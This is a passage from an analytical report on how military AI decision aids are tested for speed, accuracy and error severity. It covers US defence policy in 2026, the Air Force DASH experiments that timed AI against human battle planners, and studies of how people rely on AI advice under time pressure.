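Testing is possible under a 30-day target. Ruling out a serious-error rate of one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 cases. If an expert took half an hour to mark each case, the work would take 1,500 hours, or about a month for ten people. Testers could finish sooner if the vendor gave them the model before its public release.

The manual's independent dataset would also save them time by providing test cases and model answers in advance. But those 3,000 cases would cover only one use. Someone may ask an assistant to summarise a report and later ask it to compare evacuation routes, and a good result on the first task is weak evidence that it will do well on the second.

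The strategy proposes field testing as an alternative, with operators using the AI, giving feedback within days and receiving updates quickly. This has the advantage of real users and conditions, and testing continues as the model changes, as the National Academies recommended. However, users can report only the errors they notice, so field feedback would need to be combined with deliberate checks for omissions and other hidden faults.

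### What the waiver board can waive

The board sits under the research and engineering undersecretary, whose office also published the developmental guidebook. Under the manual, however, the director of operational testing approves any exceptions for systems on the director's oversight list. The board's authority appears broad enough to cover the manual, which is department policy, not law, but the strategy does not specify how that authority relates to the director's.

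The board cannot waive statutes. Congress established the operational test office by law and requires major weapon programmes to complete operational testing before full production. An assistant that the department rents from a software company would probably not count as a major weapon programme, so this legal protection is weakest for the aids that the manual already leaves out. The strategy does not require the board to publish its waivers, so outsiders would struggle to tell how often the board waives tests.

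### The case that delay is a risk

Hegseth argued for the change on the grounds that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." According to the strategy, commercial models are improving quickly, and troops should not have to work with models that are "months or years old". Hegseth also said the department now treats barriers in areas such as testing as "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences", as reported in Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. Emil Michael, the undersecretary for research and engineering, went further, saying "Speed defines victory in the AI era" in GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*.

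The argument has merit, because a test does harm when it keeps a better aid from its users. A hypothetical office handles 10,000 cases a month with a model that makes 100 serious errors. A new model would halve that number, so a month spent testing it would result in 50 avoidable serious errors.

Suppose there is a one in ten chance that the new model has a hidden fault, and that the test would find it. Waiting then leads to an average of 45 errors, because it leads to none if the model is faulty. The test is worth the delay if the fault would have caused more than 450 extra serious errors before anyone noticed. Whether that is likely depends on how many people use the model, what they use it for, and how soon they would spot the problem.

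The strategy gives no figures for either risk, and it applies the same judgement to a tool for drafting emails and one for planning attacks. That judgement is probably right for the email tool, but a single hidden fault in the planning tool could kill people. A department that cut back testing of the planning tool would also lose much of the evidence it needs to check whether its judgement was correct.

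### The June 2026 memorandum

In June 2026, President Trump extended the drive for speed to the entire national security apparatus, including the intelligence agencies. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) calls for making the most advanced models broadly available to national security staff "without delay". Agencies had 120 days to change their procurement processes to take on new models rapidly. The memorandum does not include the January strategy's 30-day target or waiver board.

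The memorandum also requires testing, as part of the "rigorous" security and functionality measures it calls for. AI systems must be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. "Reliability" means performing as required, without failure, under given conditions. "Robustness" means maintaining a level of performance in varied circumstances, including ones outside the intended operating conditions. A tester could measure both by accuracy, but neither definition distinguishes a trivial failure from a disastrous one.

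Trump also ordered a plan for computing resources that should include an AI test range. He gave defence and intelligence officials 120 days, until 3 October 2026, to submit standard test methods for national security AI. The methods could fill the gap that the manual leaves for generative AI, but they may remain secret because officials are to publish them only "where appropriate".

Commentators have read the memorandum in opposite ways. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) described it as a shift in priority from cautious governance to speed of adoption. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, saw it and an executive order on AI security as signs of a more cautious approach. They differ partly because Small Wars Journal compared the memorandum with the Biden administration directive it replaced, while Klare compared it with Trump's earlier policies. The memorandum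 does give testing a firmer place than the January strategy did.

Trump also gave the department 90 days to update its directive on autonomous weapons. A week after the memorandum, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator, wrote to Hegseth about the dangers of a rushed revision and asked how the department would limit the risks of any change that "compresses test, evaluation, verification, and validation". The directive covers weapons, so changing it would not directly alter the rules for an assistant that writes summaries.

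### Civil and allied rules

The memorandum also told officials to bring the rules for national security AI closer to those for civil agencies where appropriate. The civil rules are in memorandum M-25-21, which the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued in April 2025. They set extra requirements for "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety.

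Before using such a system, an agency must test it in a way that reflects expected real-world results. It must also assess the system's likely impact and then monitor it for harm. Unlike the duties in the Pentagon's manual, these can cover generative AI. Speed appears mainly as a benefit an agency might claim. OMB does not set a general pass mark for accuracy or a common scale for the severity of errors. An agency's chief AI officer can waive the minimum practices for a particular use.

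The European Union's AI Act is more explicit about accuracy. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. Providers must state the level of accuracy, and the metrics used to measure it, in the system's instructions. The organisation using an aid therefore receives the figure, but the article does not require providers to publish it. Providers must also consider the severity of harm, because Article 9 requires them to manage risk, which the Act defines as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. The Act has no general requirement to measure speed.

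The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the date Article 15 would start applying to most high-risk systems. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing this to no later than December 2027 for uses such as asylum and policing, and no later than August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

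Both sets of civil rules could miss some decision aids. A department might argue that an interview summary is not a principal basis for an asylum decision, because the official can still read the transcript. The EU Act exempts some systems that only perform preparatory tasks and pose no significant risk. Yet a summary that omits an account of torture can affect the decision as much as a bad recommendation, particularly if the official is short of time.

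Britain's Ministry of Defence published its own rules in November 2024 in JSP 936, a directive on dependable AI. Defence teams must assess an AI system's risks and gather evidence that it is reliable throughout its life. The directive is closer to the EU's approach than to Hegseth's strategy because it starts from the harm a system might do. It lets the teams choose many of the measures themselves, since they know what the system is for, though they may also want it adopted.

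The table compares what each document requires. An entry of "none" means the document sets no general requirement, though a programme may add one.

| Rule | Speed | Accuracy | Error severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DoD Manual 5000.101 (excludes generative AI) | Response time | Percentage correct, precision and recall | Evaluation of consequences, with no scale |
| Developmental guidebook and CDAO frameworks | Advice only | Advice only | Advice only |
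| January 2026 strategy | Deployment speed and operational cycle time | None, unless mission impact includes it | None, unless mission impact includes it |
| June 2026 memorandum | Rapid access to new models, with no measure of the aid's own speed | Reliability and robustness, with no set measure | None |
| OMB memorandum M-25-21 | None, unless claimed as a benefit | Testing before use, with no set measure | Impact assessment, with no common scale |
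| EU AI Act, Articles 9 and 15 | None | An appropriate level, stated in the instructions | Risk management that considers severity |
| JSP 936 | None | Evidence of reliability | Risk assessment |

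## Air force experiments that timed AI against human planners

The US Air Force spent much of 2025 measuring how fast military AI works, before Hegseth made speed a target in January 2026. In three experiments in Las Vegas, called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming), it compared AI software with battle managers, the staff who direct aircraft and other forces during an operation.

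Each experiment covered one step in a battle manager's work. The steps come from the Transformational Model, an Air Force scheme that divides command and control into 52 kinds of decision, 13 of them in battle management, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force putting AI-based model for battle management decisions through its paces*. In DASH-1 the software suggested ways to respond to an object or event, such as attack, rescue or resupply. In DASH-2 it chose a weapon for a target. In DASH-3 it wrote courses of action, which are plans that specify which forces do what, when and by which route.

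### DASH-1

The first experiment took place in April 2025. Four companies and a team of Air Force programmers built tools for American and Canadian battle managers. The crews first worked through a simulated battle without the software, then a similar one with it.

In the Air Force's own account, *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*, Henley (2025) reported that crews took on average a seventh as long to make decisions with the software as without it. The software responded to more than twice as many problems as the humans alone and produced three times as many valid solutions. Colonel Christopher Cannon, who led the programme, said the software's errors were "on par with human error" but gave no error rate for the software or the humans.

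The seven-fold gain is useful because it covers the human-machine team, including any time people spent reading the software's suggestions. But the crews always worked without the software first, so they had some practice by the second battle. Practice could explain part of the gain, but is unlikely to explain all of it. The second battle may also have been easier, since the two were not identical. The usual remedy is to have half the crews start with the software and to swap the two battles around.

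### DASH-2

In July 2025, six companies and an Air Force team had two weeks to write software that would pick the best available weapon for a target. They tested it in 45-minute simulations, often with battle managers beside them suggesting changes, according to DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*. At the end, crews with the software competed against crews without it.

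Major General Robert Claude, a Space Force officer on the team behind the experiments, later told reporters that staff had produced three courses of action in about 16 minutes, while the software had produced ten in roughly eight seconds. From these figures, Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) calculated that the software was about 400 times faster.

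The software was 400 times faster per plan, averaging 0.8 seconds where staff averaged 320. A commander waiting for a set of options would get it only 120 times sooner, because the software produced a larger set in its eight seconds. Someone still has to check the plans, and the table assumes, for illustration, that a person needs one minute for each of the software's ten.

| What is timed | Staff | Software | Gain |
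|---|---|---|---|
| Average time per plan | 320 seconds | 0.8 seconds | 400-fold |
| Time until the whole set is ready | 960 seconds | 8 seconds | 120-fold |
| Time until a person has checked all ten of the software's plans | 960 seconds | 608 seconds | 1.6-fold |

If each check took more than about 95 seconds, the staff would have finished their own three plans first. Cutting the software's time from eight seconds to one would shorten the total time, including checks, by only about 1 percent.

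The last row somewhat understates the software's advantage, because it gives the commander ten checked plans instead of three and assumes that the staff's plans need no checking. If checking each of the staff's plans also took a minute, the gain would rise to about 1.9-fold. Staff could also stop checking as soon as they found a plan that would work. If 70 percent of the software's plans were viable, meaning that judges thought they could be carried out, and a one-minute check always identified the bad ones, getting one viable plan would take about 94 seconds on average. The staff needed more than five minutes to write a single plan, so the gain would be at least 3.4-fold.

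The most important number in this comparison is therefore the time a proper check takes, which the published results do not include. One minute may be too short, because Claude described the software's mistakes as subtle. His example, in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, was software choosing a weapon with an infrared sensor without allowing for cloud, which can hide the target from the sensor. To spot this, a checker would have to know how the weapon finds its target and look up the weather.

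### How accurate the DASH-2 software was

Claude said the plans "weren't necessarily completely viable". A few days earlier, the Air Force had put the software's accuracy "on par with human performance", according to Henley's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*. Both statements can be true because human planners also make mistakes. If staff and software were each right 70 percent of the time, about one of the three human plans would be bad, as would three of the ten machine plans. Whoever checked the software's plans would have more bad ones to find, even though the error rate was the same.

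The 70 percent in this example comes from one company's software. Colonel John Ohlund, who by then directed the programme, said that a single fix to its algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from about 70 percent to more than 90. By his figures, one fault caused at least two thirds of the tool's errors. Asking for ten options may therefore give a commander little protection, because all ten may share the same fault.

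Two companies' tools each generated more than 6,000 solutions in an hour, but for only about 20 problems, which limits how much evidence the experiment provides. Each tool produced roughly 300 solutions per problem, many of them probably variations on one idea. If the software ignored cloud on one problem, it could get hundreds of answers wrong for the same reason. A tester who treated the 6,000 solutions as separate trials would be far too confident in the accuracy figure, especially for rare and serious errors, which can take thousands of independent trials to rule out.

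Checking 6,000 solutions at one minute each would take 100 hours, so the tools ranked their suggestions. A battle manager would normally look at only the first few. The accuracy of those few matters much more than the accuracy of the whole list, but the Air Force did not report it separately.

The speed figures for DASH-2 differ widely. Claude's numbers imply that the software produced a set of plans 120 times faster, whereas Ohlund told DefenseScoop that machines made recommendations 16 times faster. One participating airman put the unaided process at about 10 minutes, rather than 16 minutes. Ohlund may have averaged over all the tools, or included some of the time people spent using them. The difference is big enough that a buyer would need to know exactly when each measurement started and stopped.

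### DASH-3

By September 2025 the software was writing full courses of action. Six companies and an Air Force team took part again, with battle managers from the United States, Canada and Britain. Some problems were routine for an air force, such as planning an airstrike or rerouting aircraft whose base had been damaged. Others were much less familiar, such as investigating a strange electromagnetic signal or protecting a disabled, drifting Navy ship.

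In one air force experiment, the software appeared to beat people on accuracy as well as speed. Henley reported in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that 97 percent of the best tool's solutions were viable and tactically valid. People took around 19 minutes, and 48 percent of their solutions met that standard.

The software's speed is again unclear. Ohlund said it was "up to 90% faster" than traditional methods. If that means it took 90 percent less time, it needed about 1.9 minutes. But Ohlund also said the tools generated courses of action in under a minute, which would be a reduction of at least 95 percent. That is more than "up to 90%" allows, so the two statements probably describe different tools, tasks or spans of time.

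It is also unclear whether the fastest tool was the most accurate. The "up to 90% faster" figure is for the fastest results, and the 97 percent figure is for the most accurate. If those results came from different companies, the Air Force would need both speed and accuracy figures for each tool to choose between them, and it didn't publish those.

### Comparing the best tool with typical people

The 97 percent is the best tool's score, while the 48 percent appears to describe the human participants as a group. It would be fairer to compare the average tool with the average crew, or the best tool with the best crew.

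Picking the best tool after the scores are in also makes it look better than it is, because the top scorer is usually lucky as well as good. Suppose seven tools are equally good and get 80 percent of plans right in the long run. If judges mark 20 plans from each, the best of the seven will score about 91 percent on average. Such luck could not explain the whole gap between 48 and 97 percent, but it could add several points to the best tool's score. The obvious check is to run that tool again on new problems.

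The conditions also favoured the software, as Ohlund acknowledged in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*. Most of the battle managers had trained for air operations, but they had one hour to solve problems that also involved ships, satellites and electronic warfare. One manager was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The managers worked on unfamiliar, unclassified systems, and the organisers deliberately put them under stress.

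People and software received the same briefing of about 20 pages, including spreadsheets of missile and jammer statistics. Some people forgot or misremembered parts of it under pressure. The company behind the 97 percent tool had tidied the spreadsheets and translated the written passages beforehand so that its software could use them. The software's time does not include this human work. If the work had taken, for illustration, 40 hours, the tool would have had to save 18 minutes on each of about 133 plans to make up for it. A large headquarters might produce that many plans in days, unless the data changed and someone had to redo the work.

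The 48 percent figure is therefore a poor guide to how well planners do their normal jobs. It may be a better guide to how they would do in the first days of a war that forced them to use unfamiliar weapons from other services, which is what the Air Force wanted to know. A second comparison using routine problems would show how much of the software's advantage depends on the planners being unfamiliar with the problems.

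### What "viable" measures

DASH-3 had no answer key, so the ground truth was someone's judgement of whether each plan would work. Breaking Defense reported that the Air Force evaluated the plans, but neither Breaking Defense nor Henley identified the judges or said whether they knew which plans came from software.

Knowing which plans came from AI could lead judges to raise or lower their scores. An officer who distrusts AI may look harder for faults in its plans, while one who has spent months promoting the programme may judge them leniently. Organisers can largely prevent this by putting all the plans into the same format, mixing them up and removing any sign of how long they took. They can also have two judges mark each plan separately and publish how often the judges agree. If two experienced officers disagreed about one plan in five, a difference of a few points between tools would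 be weak evidence that one was better.

Viability also does not distinguish an excellent plan from one that would barely work, or a plan that would lose three aircraft from one that would lose fewer. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, one of the participants, described some of the software's outputs as "about 80% solutions" that gave the crew a starting point. Either the judges counted plans like these as viable even though a person still had to finish them, or Nguyen was probably using one of the weaker tools.

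Viability also doesn't measure how severe an error is. A plan that fails because a tanker arrives ten minutes late counts the same as one that fails because it sends a strike into an area full of civilians. At the published rates, 52 of every 100 human plans would be unviable, compared with 3 of every 100 from the best tool. If people caught bad plans from both sources equally often, the tool would do more harm only if its average failure were more than roughly 17 times as harmful as a human one.

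That margin is wide enough to make the DASH-3 result look good for the software even without grading the errors. But a difference that large is possible in war. People in an unfamiliar exercise might mostly make obvious mistakes that a colleague would notice, such as using a jammer with too little range, while a few subtle mistakes by software that is usually right could reach the aircrew. The judges could settle the question by sorting the failed plans into three or four grades of harm and reporting the number in each grade for both people and software.

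The organisers did watch for hallucinations, or invented facts, and Ohlund said the team saw none in DASH-3. That is good news, but it doesn't cover omissions such as the cloud mistake in DASH-2. The DASH-3 simulation also could not fully include weather, so people introduced its effects by hand, for example by announcing that an airfield had closed. The experiment was therefore a limited test of whether developers had fixed the kind of mistake Claude described.

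### Why the Air Force designed them this way

Many of these weaknesses follow from what the Air Force wanted to learn. DASH was a series of experiments, not acceptance tests. Ohlund said in SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’* that the team was examining two hypotheses. One concerned human decision-making and whether industry had tools the service could buy and use quickly. The other was whether the Transformational Model described decisions well enough for companies to write software from it. Looking at the best tool is reasonable for both purposes, since the service would not buy the worst one.

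The exercise was unclassified and used made-up data because getting new software certified for classified networks can take months. This let the companies join and made it easier for allies to take part. The organisers chose problems that involved more than one service because they expect future wars to involve such problems. They also mixed junior and senior operators and rotated them through the exercise, which was good practice.

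Companies had two weeks to write their code, which showed how quickly they could respond. Claude blamed the short deadline for some of the DASH-2 mistakes and said developers would get longer if the Air Force decided to build such tools "for real". After DASH-3, Ohlund said that none of the companies' tools was ready for operational use. He added that generating courses of action was only one of 13 steps towards a plan that forces could carry out.

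The service also hopes to use the results to write requirements for software it will buy later. Colonel Jonathan Zall, who developed the Transformational Model, told DefenseScoop, "We're not professional scientists", but said the team was trying to follow the scientific method. By that standard, DASH gives fairly strong evidence that companies can quickly build software that suggests weapons and plans much faster than people can, but weaker evidence that a real headquarters would make better decisions with it. The battle managers had helped shape the tools they were using. The operational test office had excluded participants in the developmental flights from the AWACS test to avoid this problem.

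Officials would mislead people if they quoted "97 percent against 48" as though it came from an operational test. The figures do not include Ohlund's caveats, most of which he gave in a later interview, not in the official article.

### The 2026 experiments

In May 2026 the Air Force combined the three steps in an experiment called MASH. Software from different companies handled possible actions, then weapons, then courses of action, passing results from each step to the next. Space Force personnel worked alongside the airmen, and four allied nations observed.

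*Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* (Henley) reports that, according to Captain Adam Sochia, a battle manager, a task had taken his team 50 minutes to an hour a week earlier. With the software, they could do five or six in that time, or one every 8 to 12 minutes. This is one officer's estimate, and the team had also had a week's practice. Still, the five- or six-fold gain is close to the seven-fold gain in DASH-1, the other figure for people working with the software. Both are far below the 120-fold and 400-fold figures for software alone, as expected if people spend most of the remaining time reading, checking and deciding.

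Linking the steps also creates more chances for error. If each of three tools were right 97 percent of the time, and any mistake spoiled the final plan, about 91 percent of plans would be sound. Over all 13 steps, the figure would fall to 67 percent. These figures assume that errors are independent and that nobody catches them along the way. Testers therefore need to score the finished plan as well as each tool's output.

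The Air Force reported that the number and quality of courses of action rose remarkably in MASH's second week, but it gave no figures for either. Ohlund told DefenseScoop that analysis was still under way and that early trends showed much faster decisions (*Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*).

Another DASH followed in July 2026, with a Space Force officer leading the crew. During each trial, new software gave developers and operators measurements of how the process was running, according to Henley in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*. Quick feedback can help developers improve their tools, but if the measurements are mostly timings, developers may make the tools faster but the plans worse, as Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts.

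Ohlund also wants future experiments to pose ambiguous problems that have no perfect answer. Such problems would be more realistic, but they would make viability harder to judge and agreement between judges even more important.

The table compares what the Air Force published about each experiment.

| Experiment | Speed | Accuracy | Error severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH-1, April 2025 | Decision time cut to a seventh | Errors "on par" with humans, no rate | None |
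| DASH-2, July 2025 | 8 seconds against 16 minutes | "On par" with humans; one tool about 70 percent valid | One example, no count |
| DASH-3, September 2025 | Under a minute against about 19 minutes | 97 percent viable for the best tool, 48 percent for people | None |
| MASH, May 2026 | Five or six tasks in the time of one | Said to have improved, no figure | None |
| DASH, July 2026 | No figure | No figure | None |

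The Air Force measured more than it published. In DASH-2 it recorded speed, quantity and quality, and researchers collected data on the operators' workload. It may also have graded the failed plans by seriousness. Measuring speed does not seem to have stopped the service from measuring accuracy, since the 2025 experiments measured both. The seriousness of failures seems to have had a lower priority from the start. When the same squadron ran a large experiment in 2024, it measured the "speed, scale, and accuracy" of the steps leading to an attack, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force plans to add ‘science’ to the ‘art’ of war*.

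### Similar work elsewhere

The Brazilian Air Force has published a much smaller comparison that gives time and accuracy for the same test. Dantas, Cunha and Dietzsch (2026), in *Offline Multimodal Large Language Models for Decision Support in Air Operations*, gave four image analysts ten multiple-choice questions on the manual they use to identify radars and other electronic targets. The analysts could consult the manual and took 26.5 minutes on average. A language model running offline on a laptop took 7.1 minutes and answered eight questions correctly.

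The model was 3.7 times faster than the analysts, and the researchers report that its score matched theirs. All questions counted equally, so the test could not measure whether the model's two errors would have mattered in practice. The analysts worked without the model, and the researchers plan to test the two together later. They describe the study as a pilot, and with four people and ten questions, it is too small to support much more than preliminary conclusions.

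*AGAMOTTO* (Corbett, 2026) describes a prototype from the US Army Cyber Institute that would let the leader of a small unit try out a plan in a simulator or have an AI search for a better one. The software has to return a result within six hours because small units usually have only hours to plan, but finishing in one hour would not count as a better result. A study of whether it saves leaders time and effort is still to come.

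To train the AI to attack an enemy squad, Corbett had to assign numbers to good and bad outcomes, which the DASH results do not do. The AI gains 5 points for destroying the squad and 0.45 for each enemy soldier killed, and loses 0.5 for each of its own soldiers killed. Each side has about ten soldiers. Ignoring small adjustments for movement and collisions, the AI would score 9.5 points for destroying all ten enemies without loss, and 5 points for doing so while losing nine of its own ten soldiers. A judge who asked only whether the mission succeeded would pass both plans, but under Corbett's weights the second is worth a little over half as much as the first. An officer who thinks that score is far too generous to the second plan can see which number to change.

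## Experiments on people who use AI advice under time pressure

The Air Force experiments measured the accuracy of software and people separately. In a real headquarters, a person would decide what to do with the software's recommendations, so the result would depend on which ones that person accepted. Researchers have studied these decisions in controlled experiments, often under time pressure.

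Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, call it over-reliance when someone accepts wrong advice and under-reliance when someone rejects right advice. Both have cost lives. In 2003, faults in the automated tracking and identification functions of the Patriot air-defence missile contributed to two accidents that killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, put part of the blame on an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings. In 1988, the combat system aboard the USS *Vincennes* correctly identified an aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew rejected this and shot it down, as Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026) recount in *What is Human in Judgment?*

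### Why an accurate aid can make an inaccurate team

In an invented example, two offices use the same aid on 100 yes-or-no decisions. The aid is right in 90 cases and wrong in 10. An official who rejects correct advice gets the case wrong.

| | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts right advice | 80 | 84 |
| Rejects right advice | 10 | 6 |
| Accepts wrong advice | 6 | 2 |
| Rejects wrong advice | 4 | 8 |
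| Cases decided correctly | 84 | 92 |

Both offices accept the aid's advice in 86 cases, but Office B gets 92 cases right and Office A gets 84. Office A would get 90 right by accepting all of the aid's advice. A tester who recorded only how often officials agreed with the aid would miss the difference between the offices.

As with the plans in DASH-2, checking advice can use up much of the time the aid saves, and rejected advice adds to the work. For example, an official might need 10 minutes to decide a case without the aid, 4 minutes to check its advice, and another 10 minutes to start over after rejecting it. Deciding 100 cases would then take 1,000 minutes without the aid and 540 minutes with it, if the official rejected the advice in 14 of them. If each check took 9 minutes, the total with the aid would rise to 1,040 minutes.

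Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, found that people helped by a simulated face recognition system were less accurate than the system alone. They asked 129 online volunteers whether pairs of photographs showed the same person. Each pair stayed on screen for 2, 5 or 10 seconds. The volunteers answered, saw the system's verdict, and could then change their answer. They knew the system was right 92.3 percent of the time. Their accuracy rose from 65.3 percent to 78.9 percent with its help, but they would have reached 92.3 percent by accepting every verdict.

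Most wrong answers came from under-reliance on the system. The average volunteer got about 16 of 78 answers wrong. The system made only six errors, so at least ten of the volunteer's wrong answers came from rejecting a correct verdict.

Volunteers changed their answers more often after a 2-second look (17.7 percent of pairs) than after a 10-second look (14.8 percent). Hua and colleagues found no significant rise in the acceptance of wrong verdicts, but there were only two wrong verdicts at each time limit, so they could easily have missed a rise. The photographs had also disappeared by the time the verdict came up, so the volunteers could not check it against them.

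### Showing the advice before or after the person's own answer

*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023) varied both the time pressure and when the advice appeared. Online volunteers prescribed medicines to imaginary aliens by working through a set of logical rules. The AI recommended the best medicine 60 percent of the time, a second-best one 20 percent and a wrong one 20 percent. Some volunteers saw its advice along with the puzzle, and others saw it only after giving their own answer.

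In the main experiment, half of the 316 people worked with an on-screen timer and a recommended time of one minute per puzzle. The accuracy score gives half marks for a second-best medicine. The last column shows how often people gave the same answer as the AI when its advice was wrong or second-best.

| | Time per puzzle | Accuracy score | Matched flawed advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No timer, advice first | 76 seconds | 77% | 41% |
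| No timer, advice after | 79 seconds | 79% | 36% |
| Timer, advice first | 41 seconds | 74% | 59% |
| Timer, advice after | 55 seconds | 76% | 44% |

With the timers on, showing the advice first saved 14 seconds a puzzle, and the difference in accuracy was small enough to be chance. But people also followed flawed advice 15 percentage points more often, or on about six more of every 100 puzzles overall. If accuracy was really the same, they must have made fewer mistakes of their own to offset the extra ones they took from the AI. A tester who recorded only speed and accuracy would miss the extra reliance on flawed advice and choose to show the advice first.

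That exchange can be bad even when the total number of errors stays the same, because people who follow the same aid make the same mistakes. A second reviewer who also uses the aid is less likely to catch them.

In an earlier experiment with 159 people, Swaroop and colleagues alternated timed and untimed blocks. People who had worked under time pressure kept working quickly in later untimed blocks. A tester who compares timed and untimed work should therefore use different people for each, or the comparison will understate the effect of time pressure.

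*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which 70 American doctors had an hour to diagnose up to six difficult cases with an assistant built on GPT-4, and were told to put quality before quantity. Graders who did not know where the answers came from scored doctors at 85 percent when the assistant went first and 82 percent when it went second, a difference that could be chance. Doctors scored 75 percent before they saw any AI advice, and the assistant alone scored 87 percent.

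Doctors who saw the advice first did 8.9 percent better on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts that most affect a patient. They took 631 seconds a case, against 688 for those who saw it second, a difference that could again be due to chance.

These results may differ from Swaroop and colleagues' partly because of the quality of the advice. Showing an aid's answer first does little harm when the aid is nearly always right. The doctors also had no countdown. The second opinion may not have been independent, because the assistant could see the doctor's answers and the researchers noticed signs that those answers influenced its analysis. Everett and colleagues did not report separately how doctors responded to right and wrong advice, so we can't tell from the trial whether seeing the advice first made them more likely to accept errors.

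### Pathologists with ten seconds to decide

*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 people who worked in pathology, just over half of them for more than 15 years. They estimated the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with estimates from a working AI model. In each round, they had a 10-second countdown for half the images.

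The AI helped on average, cutting the typical error from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it.

The researchers also checked whether each estimate fell on the correct side of 25 percent, the share of tumour cells that one kind of DNA test requires. Overestimating the share can lead to a false negative and the wrong treatment. In 67 of 560 assessments, the pathologists moved their estimate to the other side of 25 percent to agree with the AI. Although the AI improved the average estimate, only 29 of these changes corrected an error, while 38 introduced one. Some of the changes may have been ordinary inconsistency, since people rarely give exactly the same estimate two weeks apart.

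Harmful changes were equally common with and without the countdown, at 19 each, but the resulting estimates were off by an average of 27.8 points with the countdown and 19.4 without it. With so few cases, this gap could be due to chance. If it is real, a tester who counted errors without measuring their size would miss the harm done by the time pressure.

This may be because the pathologists gave the AI more weight when hurried. Their average weight rose from 0.48 to 0.54, where 0 means ignoring the AI's estimate and 1 means adopting it completely.

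### Identifying aircraft and other targets

Horowitz and Kahn gave 9,000 adults in nine countries 7 or 10 seconds to judge whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or an enemy. Most then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. After AI advice, 25 percent of people with a moderate background in AI switched, compared with 20 percent of those with the least background and 16 percent of those with the most. The researchers suggest that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in the technology.

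People switched about 3 percentage points more often in the harder rounds. Those rounds had both a shorter time limit and more heavily obscured aircraft, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of time. Switching is also an ambiguous measure, because the recommendations were right about half the time.

Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, where people could check the AI's advice against the picture, cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9 percent of all trials and civilians in 9.0 percent. Counting only the trials in which the AI was wrong, the researchers estimate that cadets switched in 8.3 percent and civilians in 18.2 percent.

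Cadets reportedly rejected correct advice in about 44 percent of trials and civilians in about 45 percent, but these figures probably overstate under-reliance. Each cadet did five easier rounds, and about four in nine rounds included AI advice, which makes roughly 524 trials with advice across all cadets. The analysis covers 516, nearly all of them, so it appears to include trials in which the cadet already agreed with the AI. If so, a cadet who was right from the start and had no reason to switch would count as having rejected correct advice.

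*The Timing Dependencies of Trust* (Baker, Hinton and colleagues, 2026) compared a fast, less accurate aid with a slower, more accurate one. One of the researchers worked for Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory. Seventeen people looked for targets during a simulated drone flight and had 2.5 seconds to respond to each object. When the aid was right, they scored 87 percent with the fast one and 90 percent with the slow one. When it was wrong, they scored 50 percent with the fast one, no better than chance, and 61 percent with the slow one.

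If both aids were equally accurate, say right in 90 percent of cases, people would still do worse with the fast one, getting 83 percent right instead of 87 percent. But the experiment changed speed and accuracy together, so it cannot show which made people easier to mislead, and its sample of 17 people was small.

### Does time pressure always increase reliance?

Other experiments have found the opposite. Swaroop and colleagues cite work by Cao and others in which people gave an answer, saw the AI's advice and then had little time to reconsider. Time pressure usually made them rely on the advice less. A plausible explanation is that hurried people do whatever is quickest, which is to accept the advice if they see it before answering, or to keep their own answer if they have already given one. If so, the effect of a deadline depends on the design of the screen, so testers would need to use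 the same screen as the real users.

### How far volunteers resemble trained staff

Novices took part in 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed. Such participants lose little by making a mistake and often know little about the task. In the aircraft experiment, the civilians got 52 percent of the practice rounds right, compared with 77 percent for the cadets. It is reasonable for someone who is almost guessing to follow advice from a supposedly well-tested system.

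Trained people generally resist wrong advice better than untrained people, but far from completely. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with online volunteers on teaching decisions. When the AI's label was wrong, tutors were wrong 66.0 percent of the time and volunteers 75.5 percent. In *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, a study of ear infections, wrong advice misled medical students the most and doctors with at least 11 years' experience the least.

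Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, wrong suggestions cut the share of mammograms that inexperienced radiologists rated correctly from 80 percent to 20 percent. Among very experienced radiologists, the share fell from 82 percent to 46 percent.

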